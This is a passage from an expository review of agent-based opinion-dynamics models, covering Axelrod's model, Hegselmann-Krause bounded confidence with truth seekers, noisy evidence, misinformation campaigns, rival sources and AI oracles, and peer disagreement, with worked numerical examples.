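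This is true even when similarity is a sign of accuracy. If agents are often right and their errors are spread over many wrong answers, two agents who agree are probably both right. But the rule doesn't use this information to decide who should copy whom. The rule also doesn't change the effect of evidence. If agents sometimes check the facts, expected accuracy still approaches the success rate of those who check.

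Neutral copying always ends in consensus, but similarity-based copying can freeze with the correct answer preserved in one region and unable to spread. In a frozen state, neighbouring regions share no traits, so at most one of any two neighbours can be right about a given question. A region that has all the answers right therefore borders only regions that have them all wrong.

An expert who never changes its mind would face a similar difficulty. If the expert is right about all five questions, its similarity to a neighbour equals that neighbour's accuracy, so the neighbours with the fewest correct answers are the least likely to learn from it. A neighbour with four correct answers has an 80% chance of learning the fifth each time it turns to the expert. A neighbour with one correct answer has a 20% chance of learning another, and would need about ten meetings on average to learn the other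 four. A neighbour with no correct answers never learns anything from the expert.

*Diffusion of innovations in Axelrod's model* (2015) studies a population in which one agent, the innovator, has a new trait that it never gives up, so the population can reach a consensus only if everyone adopts that trait. If the innovation were the correct answer, a false consensus on that feature would be impossible, but the population could still freeze with the innovator's neighbours unable to learn from the innovator. *Cultural heterogeneity constrains diffusion of innovations* (2023) models an innovation that spreads like a rumour among agents who prefer to interact with similar ones, and finds that cultural differences curb its spread.

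### Broadcasting the truth

In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci add an outside message that reaches every agent. The message, M, is a fixed list of traits. At each turn, an agent attends to the message with probability B and to a random neighbour otherwise. It copies from either by Axelrod's rule, so it can learn from the message only if the two already have a trait in common. The researchers meant the message to represent mass media, but if M is the truth, B can stand for how often agents consult the evidence.

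González-Avella and colleagues ran the model on a 50 × 50 grid with ten features and 35 possible traits per feature. Without a message, the population settled on a single culture, which could be any of the possible ones. With a weak message (B = 0.005), everyone adopted it. But when B was above about 0.05, the population split into regions, and stronger messages produced more regions. With more than about 54 traits per feature, the population stayed divided however strong the message was.

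This result is easier to understand in the extreme case where agents attend only to the message. An agent who shares a trait with M at the start eventually copies the rest, and one who shares none never changes. With ten features and 35 traits, about 25% of agents start with a trait in common with M. The other 75% need contact with their neighbours to acquire one. Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, therefore attribute the unity of the population to the neighbours rather than the message. González-Avella and colleagues add that a strong message creates separate groups that hold M so quickly that the agents around them have no time to pick up a shared trait.

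A less disordered population is not necessarily more accurate. If M is the truth, a population with no message reaches perfect agreement, but its expected accuracy is 1 in 35, or about 3%. A population that attends only to the message ends up divided but is about 25% accurate. The weak message produces both agreement and full accuracy, because the message supplies the right answers and copying between neighbours makes more agents receptive to them.

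This success may depend on the size of the population. In *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, Peres and Fontanari (2009) found that even the weakest message breaks up a single culture on very large grids. According to *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (2012), a population that would be divided without a message remains divided with one, but into fewer regions.

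A population may even unite around something other than the message. *Cluster size entropy in the Axelrod model of social influence* (2011) describes this outcome in fully connected networks, random networks, and networks where a few agents have very many links. Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, gave every agent some overlap with the message and varied how much confidence agents had in it. Everyone adopted the message when confidence was above a threshold, but below it the population became more uniform while aligning against the message.

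In *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, the message can also influence agents who have nothing in common with it, and it then creates order instead of disorder. The requirement of prior agreement therefore seems to make a strong message divisive. In bounded-confidence models, opinions are numbers and agents similarly ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, but the truth influences truth seekers at any distance.

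None of these studies scores agents against a fixed list of correct answers. The closest variants give agents a reason to prefer some traits or strings to others. Axelrod proposed making some traits more attractive, so that people would be more likely to switch from Roman to Arabic numerals than the reverse. In *Thinking is Social* (1998), Kennedy evaluated each agent's string by a criterion of goodness and found that interaction between neighbours improved the strings. In *Social interaction as a heuristic for combinatorial optimization problems* (2010), every string is a candidate solution to a mathematical problem and is scored by how well it solves it. An agent copies from a neighbour only if the neighbour's score is at least as good as its own. Such a rule removes the symmetry that keeps expected accuracy constant in Axelrod's model. Whether it brings agents closer to the truth depends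 on how well the score reflects the truth, and on whether a trait that works well in one string also works in another.

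## Averaging with similar opinions while some agents seek the truth

Agents in Axelrod's model take over traits whole. When a belief state is a single number, agents can compromise instead, by moving toward each other's opinions. In the bounded-confidence model, they compromise only with those who already think much as they do. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002) explores the version that most later work uses. At every step, all agents move at once:

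x_i(t+1) = the average of all opinions within ε of x_i(t), including x_i(t) itself

The confidence radius ε is the same for everyone. Suppose it is 0.2 and four agents hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.9. The first averages 0.1 and 0.2 and moves to 0.15. The second averages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 and moves to about 0.22. The third averages 0.2 and 0.35 and moves to 0.275. The fourth doesn't move, because no other opinion is within 0.2 of its own. One step later, the first three all hold about 0.21 and the fourth still holds 0.9.

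Agents never overtake each other on the opinion scale. If a gap wider than ε opens between two neighbouring opinions, it never closes, because the agents on each side average only among themselves. In every run, opinions eventually stop changing, and the number of steps this takes grows no faster than the cube of the number of agents, according to *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao, 2019).

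In 2002, Hegselmann and Krause ran a simulation of 625 agents with three different radii, using the same set of random starting opinions each time. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With ε = 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they reached consensus. Splits begin at the ends of the scale. An agent with an extreme opinion has neighbours on one side only, so it moves inward, and opinions pile up a little way in from each end. These dense groups then attract agents from the thinly populated areas around them, leaving gaps.

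This rule does not take the truth into account. When starting opinions are evenly spread, consensus usually forms near the middle of the scale, at about 0.5. If the truth T is 0.8, everyone is wrong by about 0.3.

### The pull toward the truth

In their 2006 article, Hegselmann and Krause gave some agents a second influence:

x_i(t+1) = α_i·T + (1 − α_i)·(the average of all opinions within ε of x_i(t))

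An agent with α_i > 0 is a truth seeker, while one with α_i = 0 only averages. The pull α_i is the weight given to what the agent learns from the world by experiment, calculation or experience, and 1 − α_i is the weight given to what it hears from others. In the terms used so far, the averaging is copying and the pull is guided mutation.

An agent that knew T would adopt it, which is the case α_i = 1. If T = 0.8, a lone truth seeker with α_i = 0.1 that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.35 and then to 0.395, closing a tenth of the remaining distance to T at each step. Douven and Kelp argued that the agent experiences only the evidence's effect on its opinion.

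The assumption about evidence is still strong. The push always points toward T and is strongest when the agent is most wrong. A truth seeker that kept records could work out T. If the average opinion around it was 0.25 and it ended up at 0.305 with α = 0.1, then T = (0.305 − 0.9 × 0.25)/0.1 = 0.8. The agents in the model never do this calculation, and noise in real evidence would prevent it.

### When everyone seeks the truth

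Hegselmann and Krause's Funnel theorem covers populations in which every agent is pulled toward the truth, however slightly. All the agents converge to the truth under weak conditions on how they influence one another.

The proof relies on the fact that an average of opinions cannot be farther from the truth T than the farthest of them. If M is the largest initial distance between any agent's opinion and T, the social part of the equation leaves every agent within M of T. The pull toward the truth then multiplies each agent's distance from T by at most 1 − α, where α is the smallest pull in the population. After t steps, every agent is within (1 − α)^t M of T. With α = 0.01, this limit halves about every 69 steps.

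The argument does not depend on ε or on who listens to whom. Copying cannot stop such a population from reaching the truth, and it may help, since two agents with equal and opposite errors reach T in one step if they average. The population's accuracy also has no upper limit like the one for agents who checked the facts with success rate q, because here the evidence is never wrong.

### When only some do

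Most people do no research on most questions. But according to Hegselmann and Krause's Leading-the-pack theorem, one truth seeker can be enough to bring everyone to the truth under certain conditions. The main condition is that the truth seeker's influence keeps reaching all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

Suppose again that nobody is farther from T than M. After one step, the truth seeker is within (1 − α)M of T. An agent who averages at most n opinions, including the truth seeker's, gives that opinion a weight of at least 1/n, and so comes within (1 − α/n)M one step later. The next agent in the chain comes within (1 − α/n²)M, and so on to the end of the chain. The bound on everyone's distance from T has then fallen by some fixed proportion. If the chain stays connected, this repeats and the errors shrink toward zero. The proportion can be tiny, so the last agent in a long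 chain may take very long to get close to the truth.

One can check in advance whether such chains exist when the weights are fixed, but with bounded confidence the links depend on the opinions and may break as the opinions change. Proskurnikov and colleagues show that every agent's opinion still settles down in that case. An agent ends at the truth if and only if it keeps interacting with some truth seeker, which may be itself. All other agents stop moving after finitely many steps, at a distance of at least ε from T. It is hard to tell from the starting opinions which agents these will be, and Proskurnikov and colleagues call finding the explicit relation an open problem.

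Opinions stay between 0 and 1, so if ε is larger than both T and 1 − T, every opinion is within ε of the truth and no agent can stall. If a share s of the agents do stall, the truth deviation cannot fall below ε√s. With ε = 0.2 and a fifth of the agents stalled, it is at least about 0.09.

### Truth seekers among agents who ignore the truth

In their simulations, Hegselmann and Krause never saw the other agents keep truth seekers from the truth, but they could not prove that this never happens. In *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, Kurz and Rambau (2011) proved that all truth seekers converge to T under certain conditions. The population must be finite, and the confidence radius must be the same in both directions. At every step, each truth seeker must be pulled toward T with a strength of at least some α > 0, other agents must not be pulled toward T at all, and every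 agent must give a weight of at least some β > 0 to each opinion it takes into account.

The proof tracks what Kurz and Rambau call the hope interval. On each side of T, a chain of agents runs outward from the farthest truth seeker, each within ε of the next, and the interval ends where the chain breaks. It contains the truth, all the truth seekers and every agent who can still influence them. Its ends never move outward, because no agent inside averages in an opinion from outside. While an end lies noticeably more than ε from T, at most three steps pass before one of the ends moves inward by a fixed minimum amount or an agent drops out of the interval. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the interval soon reaches little farther than ε on either side of the truth. In most cases, its length then shrinks steadily to zero.

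The exception is a non-seeker whose opinion is almost exactly ε away from T. Let T = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, with a truth seeker at 0.4 (α = 0.1) and a non-seeker at 0.001. At first they are too far apart to influence each other, and the truth seeker approaches T smoothly, reaching 0.2009 after 51 steps. But the non-seeker is now within ε of it, and at the next step averaging the two opinions pulls the truth seeker down to 0.11. Both then converge to T.

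Kurz and Rambau call this interrupted convergence and proved that it happens at most once in a run. Because of it, no formula using only ε, α, β and the number of agents can give a time after which the truth seekers stay close to the truth. If the non-seeker starts at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, contact comes after 116 steps instead of 51, and a start still closer to zero delays it further. *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System* (2010) extends the convergence result to opinions with several dimensions and bounds the rate of convergence. Such a bound has to use further information, such as how finely the starting opinions can differ.

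A truth seeker can fail to reach the truth if attention is not mutual. Suppose that T = 0.5 and a truth seeker with α = 0.1 listens to an agent at 0.4 who does not listen back. The truth seeker gets stuck at about 0.42, where the pull of the evidence balances that of its stubborn neighbour. With equal radii this cannot last, because anyone who influences a truth seeker is also influenced by it. Real groups contain both open-minded and closed-minded people, so mutual attention is probably the least realistic of the four premises.

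Mixed radii can also help a group to agree. *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) gives an example in which 300 agents, with no truth to seek, reached consensus when half had a radius of 0.11 and half 0.19, although neither radius produced consensus when all the agents shared it. Lorenz adds that such a consensus can drift far from the centre of the scale. Without truth seekers, this drift is as likely to move the consensus away from the truth as toward it.

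### Truth seekers who move too fast

Truth seekers always reach the truth in this model, so the population stalls only when they leave other agents behind. An example with two agents shows how this happens. One is a truth seeker that starts at 0.3, and the other only averages and starts at 0.2, with T = 0.8 and ε = 0.2. The table gives their opinions for three strengths of the pull toward the truth.

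| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1: truth seeker | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.330 | 0.488 | 0.760 |
| α = 0.1: other agent | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.453 | 0.755 |
| α = 0.36: truth seeker | 0.300 | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| α = 0.36: other agent | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.349 | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| α = 0.5: truth seeker | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.663 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
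| α = 0.5: other agent | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With α = 0.5, the gap after one step is 0.275. This exceeds the radius, so the second agent ignores the first from then on and stays at 0.25 permanently. With α = 0.1, the two agents stay within the radius of each other and both reach the truth.

The limit between these outcomes is easy to derive. While the agents listen to each other, both calculate the same mean opinion m. The second agent moves to m and the truth seeker to m + α(T − m), so the gap between them is α(T − m). They stay in contact if this is no larger than ε, which gives

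α ≤ ε/(T − m)

Here m = 0.25 and the limit is 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36. The pull can be too strong only at the first step, because the mean then moves toward T and every later gap is smaller. If the truth lies within ε of the mean, no pull is too strong.

The same condition holds for a larger group whose members all start within ε of one another, provided its truth seekers share the same α. If k of the n agents seek the truth, T − m is multiplied by 1 − αk/n at each step. More truth seekers therefore move the group toward the truth faster without changing the strongest pull it can tolerate. With one truth seeker among 100 agents and α = 0.1, the group takes almost 700 steps to halve its distance from the truth.

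The best strength of pull toward the truth depends on how much time the group has, because a stronger pull can leave some agents behind and still give a smaller average error at first. In the two-agent case, the pair with α = 0.5 has the smaller average error for the first 13 steps, because its truth seeker is nearly right while both agents in the slower pair are still far off. Its average error then levels off at 0.275, half the original value, while the slower pair's average error keeps falling to zero.

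Hegselmann and Krause studied larger and more varied groups in simulations published in 2006 and 2009. Each run had 100 agents, and nine scenarios differed in the share of truth seekers and the position of the truth. They ran each scenario 50 times for each of 4,000 combinations of α and ε. The average truth deviation, plotted over these combinations, formed two plateaus, a low one where the population ended close to the truth and a high one where many agents stayed far from it.

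Hegselmann and Krause found that a stronger pull does not always move a population toward the low plateau, because truth seekers who advance too fast lose contact with the rest, as in the two-agent case. The condition above suggests that this is more likely when the truth is near the end of the scale than near the centre, because T − m is then large and even a moderate pull can break the link. The condition is only a rough guide for these runs, since 100 agents with scattered opinions do not all start within ε of one another, and agents with opinions in between can keep two agents connected who would otherwise separate.

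### The 2023 correction

As the confidence radius ε grows, the model's transitions between many surviving opinions, two camps and consensus are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" (Hegselmann 2023, *Bounded Confidence Revisited*), and a consensus can break down when ε increases. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 article had described a smooth passage from many opinions through two camps to consensus, but Hegselmann later concluded that they had misread their own model.

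Such a breakdown can occur with only seven agents. If they start at 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.315, 0.6 and 0.9, they reach consensus at 0.28 with ε = 0.31, but split into five agents at 0.15 and two at 0.64 with ε = 0.32. The difference comes from the agent at 0.315. With the smaller radius, it does not average in the three agents at 0, so it moves up to about 0.41 and links the low and high opinions. With the larger radius, it includes them and moves down to 0.20, out of reach of the agent that started at 0.6 and is now at 0.53.

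Hegselmann credits Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, with an earlier description of this behaviour. Instead of individual agents, Lorenz modelled the share of a very large population holding each opinion. As he lowered ε, consensus gave way to two camps, then returned over a range of smaller values. In that range, three large groups formed with two small ones between them, and over a long time the small groups drew the large ones together. Stopping the simulation too early would have made the large groups appear permanently separate. *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model* (Deffuant, 2024) examines how the number of groups changes from one odd number to the next. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (Molignini, 2025) reports similar reversals on sparse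 networks, where adding connections can hinder consensus.

The 2002 article missed this because it averaged over many random starts and changed ε in steps of 0.01. Hegselmann instead looks for every value of ε that changes the run for one given start. The smallest such value is the smallest distance between two different starting opinions. The algorithm runs the model with ε at that value and records the smallest distance, at any step, between two agents who ignored each other. This distance is the next value, since the run stays the same until ε reaches it. The algorithm repeats this until everyone listens to everyone.

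Hegselmann conjectured that the list of values is always finite. Molignini (2025) offers a proof in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, on the grounds that the values keep rising and cannot exceed 1. This is not quite enough, because an infinite sequence can keep rising and stay below 1. But the conjecture follows from the limit on running time. For a given number of agents, every run stops within a fixed number of steps, and at each step the agents can listen to one another in only finitely many ways, so only finitely many different runs are possible.

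At these critical values, a rounding error can change the outcome. Molignini uses the starting opinions 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1, for which one critical value is exactly 3/8. With ε = 3/8, the third agent moves to 0.305 and the fourth stays at 0.68, which leaves them exactly 0.375 apart. They therefore still listen to each other, and the group reaches consensus at 0.42.

Computers normally store such numbers in binary, rounded after about 16 digits. If a program calculates the third agent's average by adding the opinions from smallest to largest, the rounding errors cancel and the result is correct. If it adds them from largest to smallest, it calculates a gap of 0.37500000000000006 and breaks the link, and the group ends in two camps at 0.22 and 0.76. Hegselmann therefore uses exact fractions. Lorenz had expected rounding to change results only slightly, not qualitatively. That may be true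 of averages over many random starts, where exact ties are rare, but evenly spaced opinions and round values of ε produce them very often.

The correction does not affect the three theorems, which are proved for any ε, or the two-agent condition. It does overturn the smooth sequence of 2002, and it weakens any claim about the precise radius at which a population starts to agree. The two plateaus in the simulations with truth seekers probably survive, because they are averages over 50 runs for each of thousands of combinations, but the exact position of the boundary between them is less certain. The proof that only finitely many radii matter does not extend to truth seekers, because an agent with a pull between 0 and 1 keeps moving closer to T and its run never stops.

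More openness can also make a population with truth seekers less accurate. Suppose T = 0.9 and, among the same seven agents, the one who already holds 0.9 is a truth seeker with α = 0.1. All seven reach the truth when ε = 0.31, but only two do when ε = 0.32, and the other five stall at 0.15.

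## Noisy evidence and false signals in bounded-confidence models

Hegselmann and Krause's truth seekers feel a pull toward exactly T. Real measurements miss, sometimes high and sometimes low, and scientists listen to some colleagues more than to others. Douven and Riegler (2010), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause model I*, allowed for both by changing the updating rule:

x_i(t+1) = α(T + e_i) + (1 − α)·(Σ w_j x_j(t) / Σ w_j)

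The error e_i is a new random number between −ζ and ζ for each agent at each step. The sums run over all agents within ε of x_i(t), including i itself, and w_j is agent j's reputation. As before, α is the weight on evidence. Douven and Riegler use α for the weight on opinions, so their α = 0.9 is α = 0.1 here.

### Speed and accuracy

In simulations with this rule, agents who put more weight on opinions and have a larger confidence radius end up closer to the truth on average, but take longer to get moderately close. Douven and Kelp illustrate this with two groups of 25 agents whose evidence can be off by up to 0.2. Agents in the first group average with others (α = 0.1, ε = 0.1), while those in the second ignore one another and give the evidence half the weight (α = 0.5, ε = 0). The second group gets near T within a few steps but remains scattered around it, while the first takes longer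 but settles closer to it. Douven and Kelp conclude that the better policy depends on whether a group needs a rough answer soon or a precise one eventually.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. An agent with ε = 0 still averages new evidence with its own previous opinion, and a small α makes it average over many past measurements. In the long run, its typical (root-mean-square) error is ζ√(α/(3(2 − α))). The table compares this with the error when all 25 agents stay within reach of one another, for ζ = 0.2.

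| | Each agent alone | All 25 average |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The published comparison corresponds roughly to the step from 0.067 to 0.012. Most of that gain in accuracy comes from the smaller α, which gives new evidence less weight, and so does the loss of speed. With α = 0.5, an agent closes half the remaining distance to T at each step on average, and with α = 0.1 only a tenth, whether or not it listens to anyone. Listening to others seems to improve accuracy with little or no loss of speed, at least when everyone can hear everyone.

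In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model II*, Riegler and Douven place 100 agents on a grid of 25 × 25 squares. The agents move about and average only with those who are both nearby and of similar opinion. A low α again gave slower but more accurate convergence. In one experiment, 25 elite scientists received exact evidence and 75 ordinary ones received evidence with errors of up to 0.2. The ordinary scientists ended much closer to T when everyone used α = 0.1 than when everyone used α = 0.9. The elite did slightly worse because they were averaging in the ordinary scientists' errors.

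Riegler and Douven varied the elite's influence by giving them twice the reputation of the others, half, or the same, and found no difference in accuracy or speed. They warn against the cynical conclusion that science could just as well honour its crackpots, since reputation has many roles that the model leaves out. Douven and Kelp also think the rule is too simple to capture the effects of reputation.

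A more specific reason may be that other agents' errors largely cancel under any of these weightings, since each error is as likely to be too high as too low. An agent's own latest error still enters its opinion with weight α, whatever anyone's reputation, and in a large group it makes up nearly all of the remaining error. Reputation should matter much more when the errors of reputed agents are all too high or all too low.

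Random changes can also affect the opinions themselves, as blind mutation. *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (Su, Chen and Hong, 2015) proved that such noise merges separate camps into a near-consensus in finite time if it is below a critical strength, and that stronger noise makes opinions diverge. The agents in this model have no truth to seek, so the near-consensus need not be accurate. But *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) adds noise to a population with some truth seekers, where reconnecting the camps is useful. With a little noise, the agent that stalled at 0.25 in the earlier two-agent example would wander until its partner could influence it again.

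### Beliefs as theories

Scientists rarely disagree about only one number. In Riegler and Douven's version, beliefs are whole theories, coded as strings of 0s and 1s with a 1 for each situation that the theory allows. An agent listens to agents whose strings differ from its own in at most ε places. Its evidence always follows from the true theory, so it is true but may be incomplete. It never rules out a situation that the true theory allows, but it may fail to rule out some that the true theory excludes.

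Take two sentences, A and B, and the four situations "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". Let the truth be "A and not B", or 0100. An agent holds 1000, and the two others it listens to hold 1001 and 1101. Its evidence is "not B", or 0101. The update is a vote on each place of the string:

1. The three agents, including the one who is updating, cast their votes. The numbers of votes for a 1 are 3, 1, 0 and 2.
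2. The evidence votes with a fixed weight relative to the agents. If it has as much weight as all three together, it adds 0, 3, 0 and 3, which makes 3, 4, 0 and 5 out of six.
3. A place with more than three votes becomes 1, and one with fewer becomes 0. The first place is tied, so a coin decides.

The agent ends with 1101 or 0101, depending on the coin toss. It began at distance 2 from the truth and is now at distance 2 or 1. If the vote produces 0000, a contradiction, the agent picks a consistent theory at random.

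In the simulations, 100 agents on the grid held theories built from four sentences, so each theory was a string of sixteen places. Agents listened to others whose strings differed from their own in at most six places, and the evidence had about 9% of the vote. When the evidence differed from the truth in at most two places (1.9 on average, by Riegler and Douven's estimate), the agents were about 0.7 places from the truth after 100 steps. When it differed in three to five places, they still came within about one place of the truth.

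Riegler and Douven suspect that something like averaging is at work. For instance, if the truth is 0100, three agents could receive the evidence 1100, 0110 and 0101. Each string has one extra 1, but in a different place, so taking the majority at each position gives 0100.

Listening to one another stopped helping when every piece of evidence was at least four places from the truth, and agents did better by following the evidence alone. Riegler and Douven attribute this to vaguer pieces of evidence also differing more from each other, which drives the agents too far apart to listen to one another. Open-mindedness mattered for the same reason. With a confidence radius of three places instead of six, the population hardly approached the truth.

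### Lies that stay within reach

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a falsehood that many agents repeat. *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Douven and Hegselmann, 2021) studies two kinds of deliberate deceit. A misinformation campaign tries to make people believe something false, whereas a disinformation campaign only tries to stop them believing the truth. In everyday usage, misinformation can also be an honest mistake. A tobacco company may need only disinformation, since doubt about the dangers of smoking can be enough to protect sales.

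The simulated populations contain truth seekers, "free riders" who average opinions without consulting the evidence, and campaigners who always state the same false opinion ρ. The evidence is exact. In one set of simulations, 50 truth seekers with α = 0.5 faced between 1 and 50 campaigners, with the truth T at 0.1 and ρ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. No truth seeker adopted the campaigners' opinion, so misinformation failed. Disinformation often succeeded, most widely when ρ was closest to the truth.

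The updating rule explains both results. If n truth seekers all hear c campaigners, they settle at a distance from T of

(1 − α)·c·(ρ − T) / (c + αn)

With 50 truth seekers, 25 campaigners and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.05, so the truth seekers end at 0.15. A bigger lie would do more damage only if the truth seekers still took it into account, and with ε = 0.2 they soon stop listening to anyone at 0.5 or 0.7. For this case, Douven and Hegselmann summed the squared errors of all truth seekers over 50 updates. The total was 15.8 without campaigners, 21.5 with ρ = 0.3, and about 15.8 with ρ = 0.5 or 0.7.

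They describe the successful lies as subtle, but the formula implies that a very small lie does little harm. The most damaging lie is about as large as the audience will tolerate. *What is the optimal way to lie?* (2025) similarly finds that a liar steering a group toward a chosen opinion can do best by staying at the edge of the listener's confidence interval.

Free riders extend the campaigners' reach. Suppose 30 campaigners hold 0.7 and the other agents have a radius of 0.4. Truth seekers near 0.1 cannot hear the campaigners, but free riders in between can hear both. With 50 free riders and 50 truth seekers, the model can have a steady state with the free riders at about 0.38 and the truth seekers at about 0.19. With a radius of 0.2, the free riders no longer link the two groups, and all the truth seekers in Douven and Hegselmann's example reached the truth. Having 10 free riders or 50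 made little difference to whether they kept truth seekers from the truth.

One defence is for agents to become more selective about whom they listen to. Douven and Hegselmann let agents average the confidence radii of those they listened to, as well as their opinions. Campaigners listen to nobody and have a radius of zero, so contact with them makes others more selective. In the test above, this removed the harm done by the lie at 0.3. In another example, it let all the truth seekers and most of the free riders reach the truth, but some free riders adopted the lie, which none had done without this defence. Douven and Hegselmann found no defence that they could recommend in general.

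*Zealot Detection in Probabilistic Social Learning Using Bounded Confidence* also uses similarity to filter out agents who always promote the same opinion. The filter works with suitable thresholds, but much less well when the learners distrust evidence. This is to be expected, since agents who learn little from evidence have no good way to recognise a false opinion.

Douven and Hegselmann point out that the same equations could describe scientists who have found the truth at ρ and will not change their opinion, while a group of conspirators moves gradually toward T and tries to persuade everyone else to follow. The simulations therefore show how a steady signal competes with a responsive group, and which of them counts as the deceiver depends only on whether accuracy is measured from ρ or T.

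### Restricted access and a rival source

In these models, evidence affects truth seekers however far their opinions are from the truth, T. Glass and Glass (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics of Social Learning with a Conflicting Source*, compare this with a version in which evidence affects a truth seeker only if its opinion is already within ε of T. This version is meant to represent truths that are accessible only to people with special expertise, such as medical or legal training. They ran 200 simulations for each setting, each with 100 agents whose starting opinions were random.

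With T = 0.75, raising the share of truth seekers from 5% to 90% hardly changed the population's average error when access to the evidence was restricted. At ε = 0.2, the agents typically formed two groups, one at the truth and one some distance from it, with truth seekers in both. The truth seekers in the distant group had no contact with the evidence or with any agent that had received it.

Under restricted access, a high α can still make truth seekers move too fast for the others, but a low α can also leave them too weakly attached to the truth. With T = 1, a low α and a radius between about 0.3 and 0.5, the other agents pulled even the truth seekers near T away from it, and everyone agreed on a value near 0.5.

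Glass and Glass then added a rival source, such as a media outlet, that always states 0.25 while the truth is 0.75. It counts as much as r ordinary agents, and everyone within ε of 0.25 listens to it. Without the source, a radius of more than 0.5 had brought all agents to T. With it, such a radius makes any consensus impossible. All agents then hear the source, but only the truth seekers feel the evidence, so the population splits. If there are m truth seekers, they settle at x* and the others at y*:

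x* = [α(m + r)·0.75 + (1 − α)·r·0.25] / (αm + r)

y* = (m·x* + r·0.25) / (m + r)

With 50 truth seekers, α = 0.5 and r = 10, the truth seekers end at about 0.68 and the others at about 0.61. The result is the same for both kinds of access because the radius is so large that every truth seeker ends within reach of the evidence. This doesn't contradict Kurz and Rambau's proof that truth seekers always reach T, because the proof requires influence to be mutual and no agent influences the source.

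Less openness would have protected this population. In one example with unrestricted access, all 100 agents reached the truth when ε was 0.38. When ε was 0.39, the agents without evidence stayed just within range of the source, and the groups settled at 0.71 and 0.63. Glass and Glass correctly stress that even a weak source prevents truth seekers from converging to the truth when the radius is large, but the error can be very small. If the source counts as one agent, the 50 truth seekers settle at 0.74 according to the formula.

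A source with no independent information can have the opposite effect. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an AI system, the Oracle, that has no access to the truth and reports the average of the agents' latest opinions. Agents give this report a weight β and update in the usual way with the remaining weight. Rodrigo simulated 500 agents with T = 0.8, radii from 0.02 to 0.16, and values of α and β from 0.01 to 0.32, running each combination five times.

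When no agents had access to the truth and all of them always consulted the Oracle, their opinions converged to about 0.5, the average starting opinion. When all agents had access to the truth, they reached T with or without the Oracle. Rodrigo had expected the Oracle to speed them up, but it could delay them considerably. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.32, the agents first gathered around the Oracle's average and then moved slowly toward the truth together.

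The Oracle was most useful when few agents had evidence. In one run where only 5% of agents had access to the truth and gave it a high weight, everyone reached T with the Oracle, but the population split in a comparable run without it. The Oracle helped because agents consulted it even when its answer lay outside their confidence radius, which maintained the chain of influence from truth seekers to everyone else that the Leading-the-pack theorem requires. When agents ignored answers outside their radius, groups could stay apart.

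Rodrigo also tried an Oracle that averaged only the opinions of agents with access to the truth, by analogy with training a language model on specialist literature. The Oracle's answers then always converged to T, but the agents' average accuracy was much the same as before. Whether agents listened to the Oracle affected their accuracy more than whose opinions it averaged. It is unclear how far this applies to real AI systems, since an average of current opinions is a very simple stand-in for a language model.

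### Disagreement between equally informed peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence, have considered it with equal care and are equally able to judge it. Some philosophers hold that peers who still disagree after sharing everything they know must revise their opinions, because neither may dismiss the other's opinion merely for being different. With numerical estimates, this can mean taking the average. If one economist expects a recovery in 2012 and a second expects it in 2016, both would move to 2014. Others hold that a peer may sometimes keep their original opinion.

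Douven and Kelp connect this dispute to the models by treating agents within ε of one another as peers. Averaging then corresponds to splitting the difference, and setting ε = 0 corresponds to going by the evidence alone. The simulations with noisy evidence showed a trade-off between accuracy and speed, so Douven and Kelp argue that no single answer can be right in all circumstances. Peers who need accuracy should split the difference, but peers who need a quick answer may do better to ignore each other.

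The calculation above weakens this argument, because the loss of speed came from giving less weight to new evidence. Douven and Hegselmann ran 1,000 simulations of 50 truth seekers, each with its own random α and ε. A larger confidence radius (ε) was associated with a smaller total error over 50 updates. Their evidence was exact, so the simulations do not directly test the noisy case, but they also suggest that listening to peers need not slow learning much.

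There are other reasons not to compromise with peers. Douven and Kelp note that scientists tend to overlook evidence against their favoured theory, so a community with several theories is less likely to miss something important. They give the example of chemists who kept working on William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights despite many contradictory observations, and who developed important new techniques while trying to explain these away as experimental errors. Peers may also disagree about how to interpret evidence. *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems* (2013) extends the Hegselmann–Krause model to agents with different systems for processing evidence, and finds that splitting the difference is then suboptimal and consensus is less valuable. Douven and Kelp think that peers who disagree must at least re-examine their own and each other's arguments, but need not always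 compromise.

All these results concern policies that agents follow over many rounds, whereas the philosophical question is usually about one disagreement. Douven and Kelp reply that an answer to every case of peer disagreement is itself a policy, and that one can judge a policy by how well it leads to the truth. They acknowledge that this equates the most rational response with the one that best leads to the truth.

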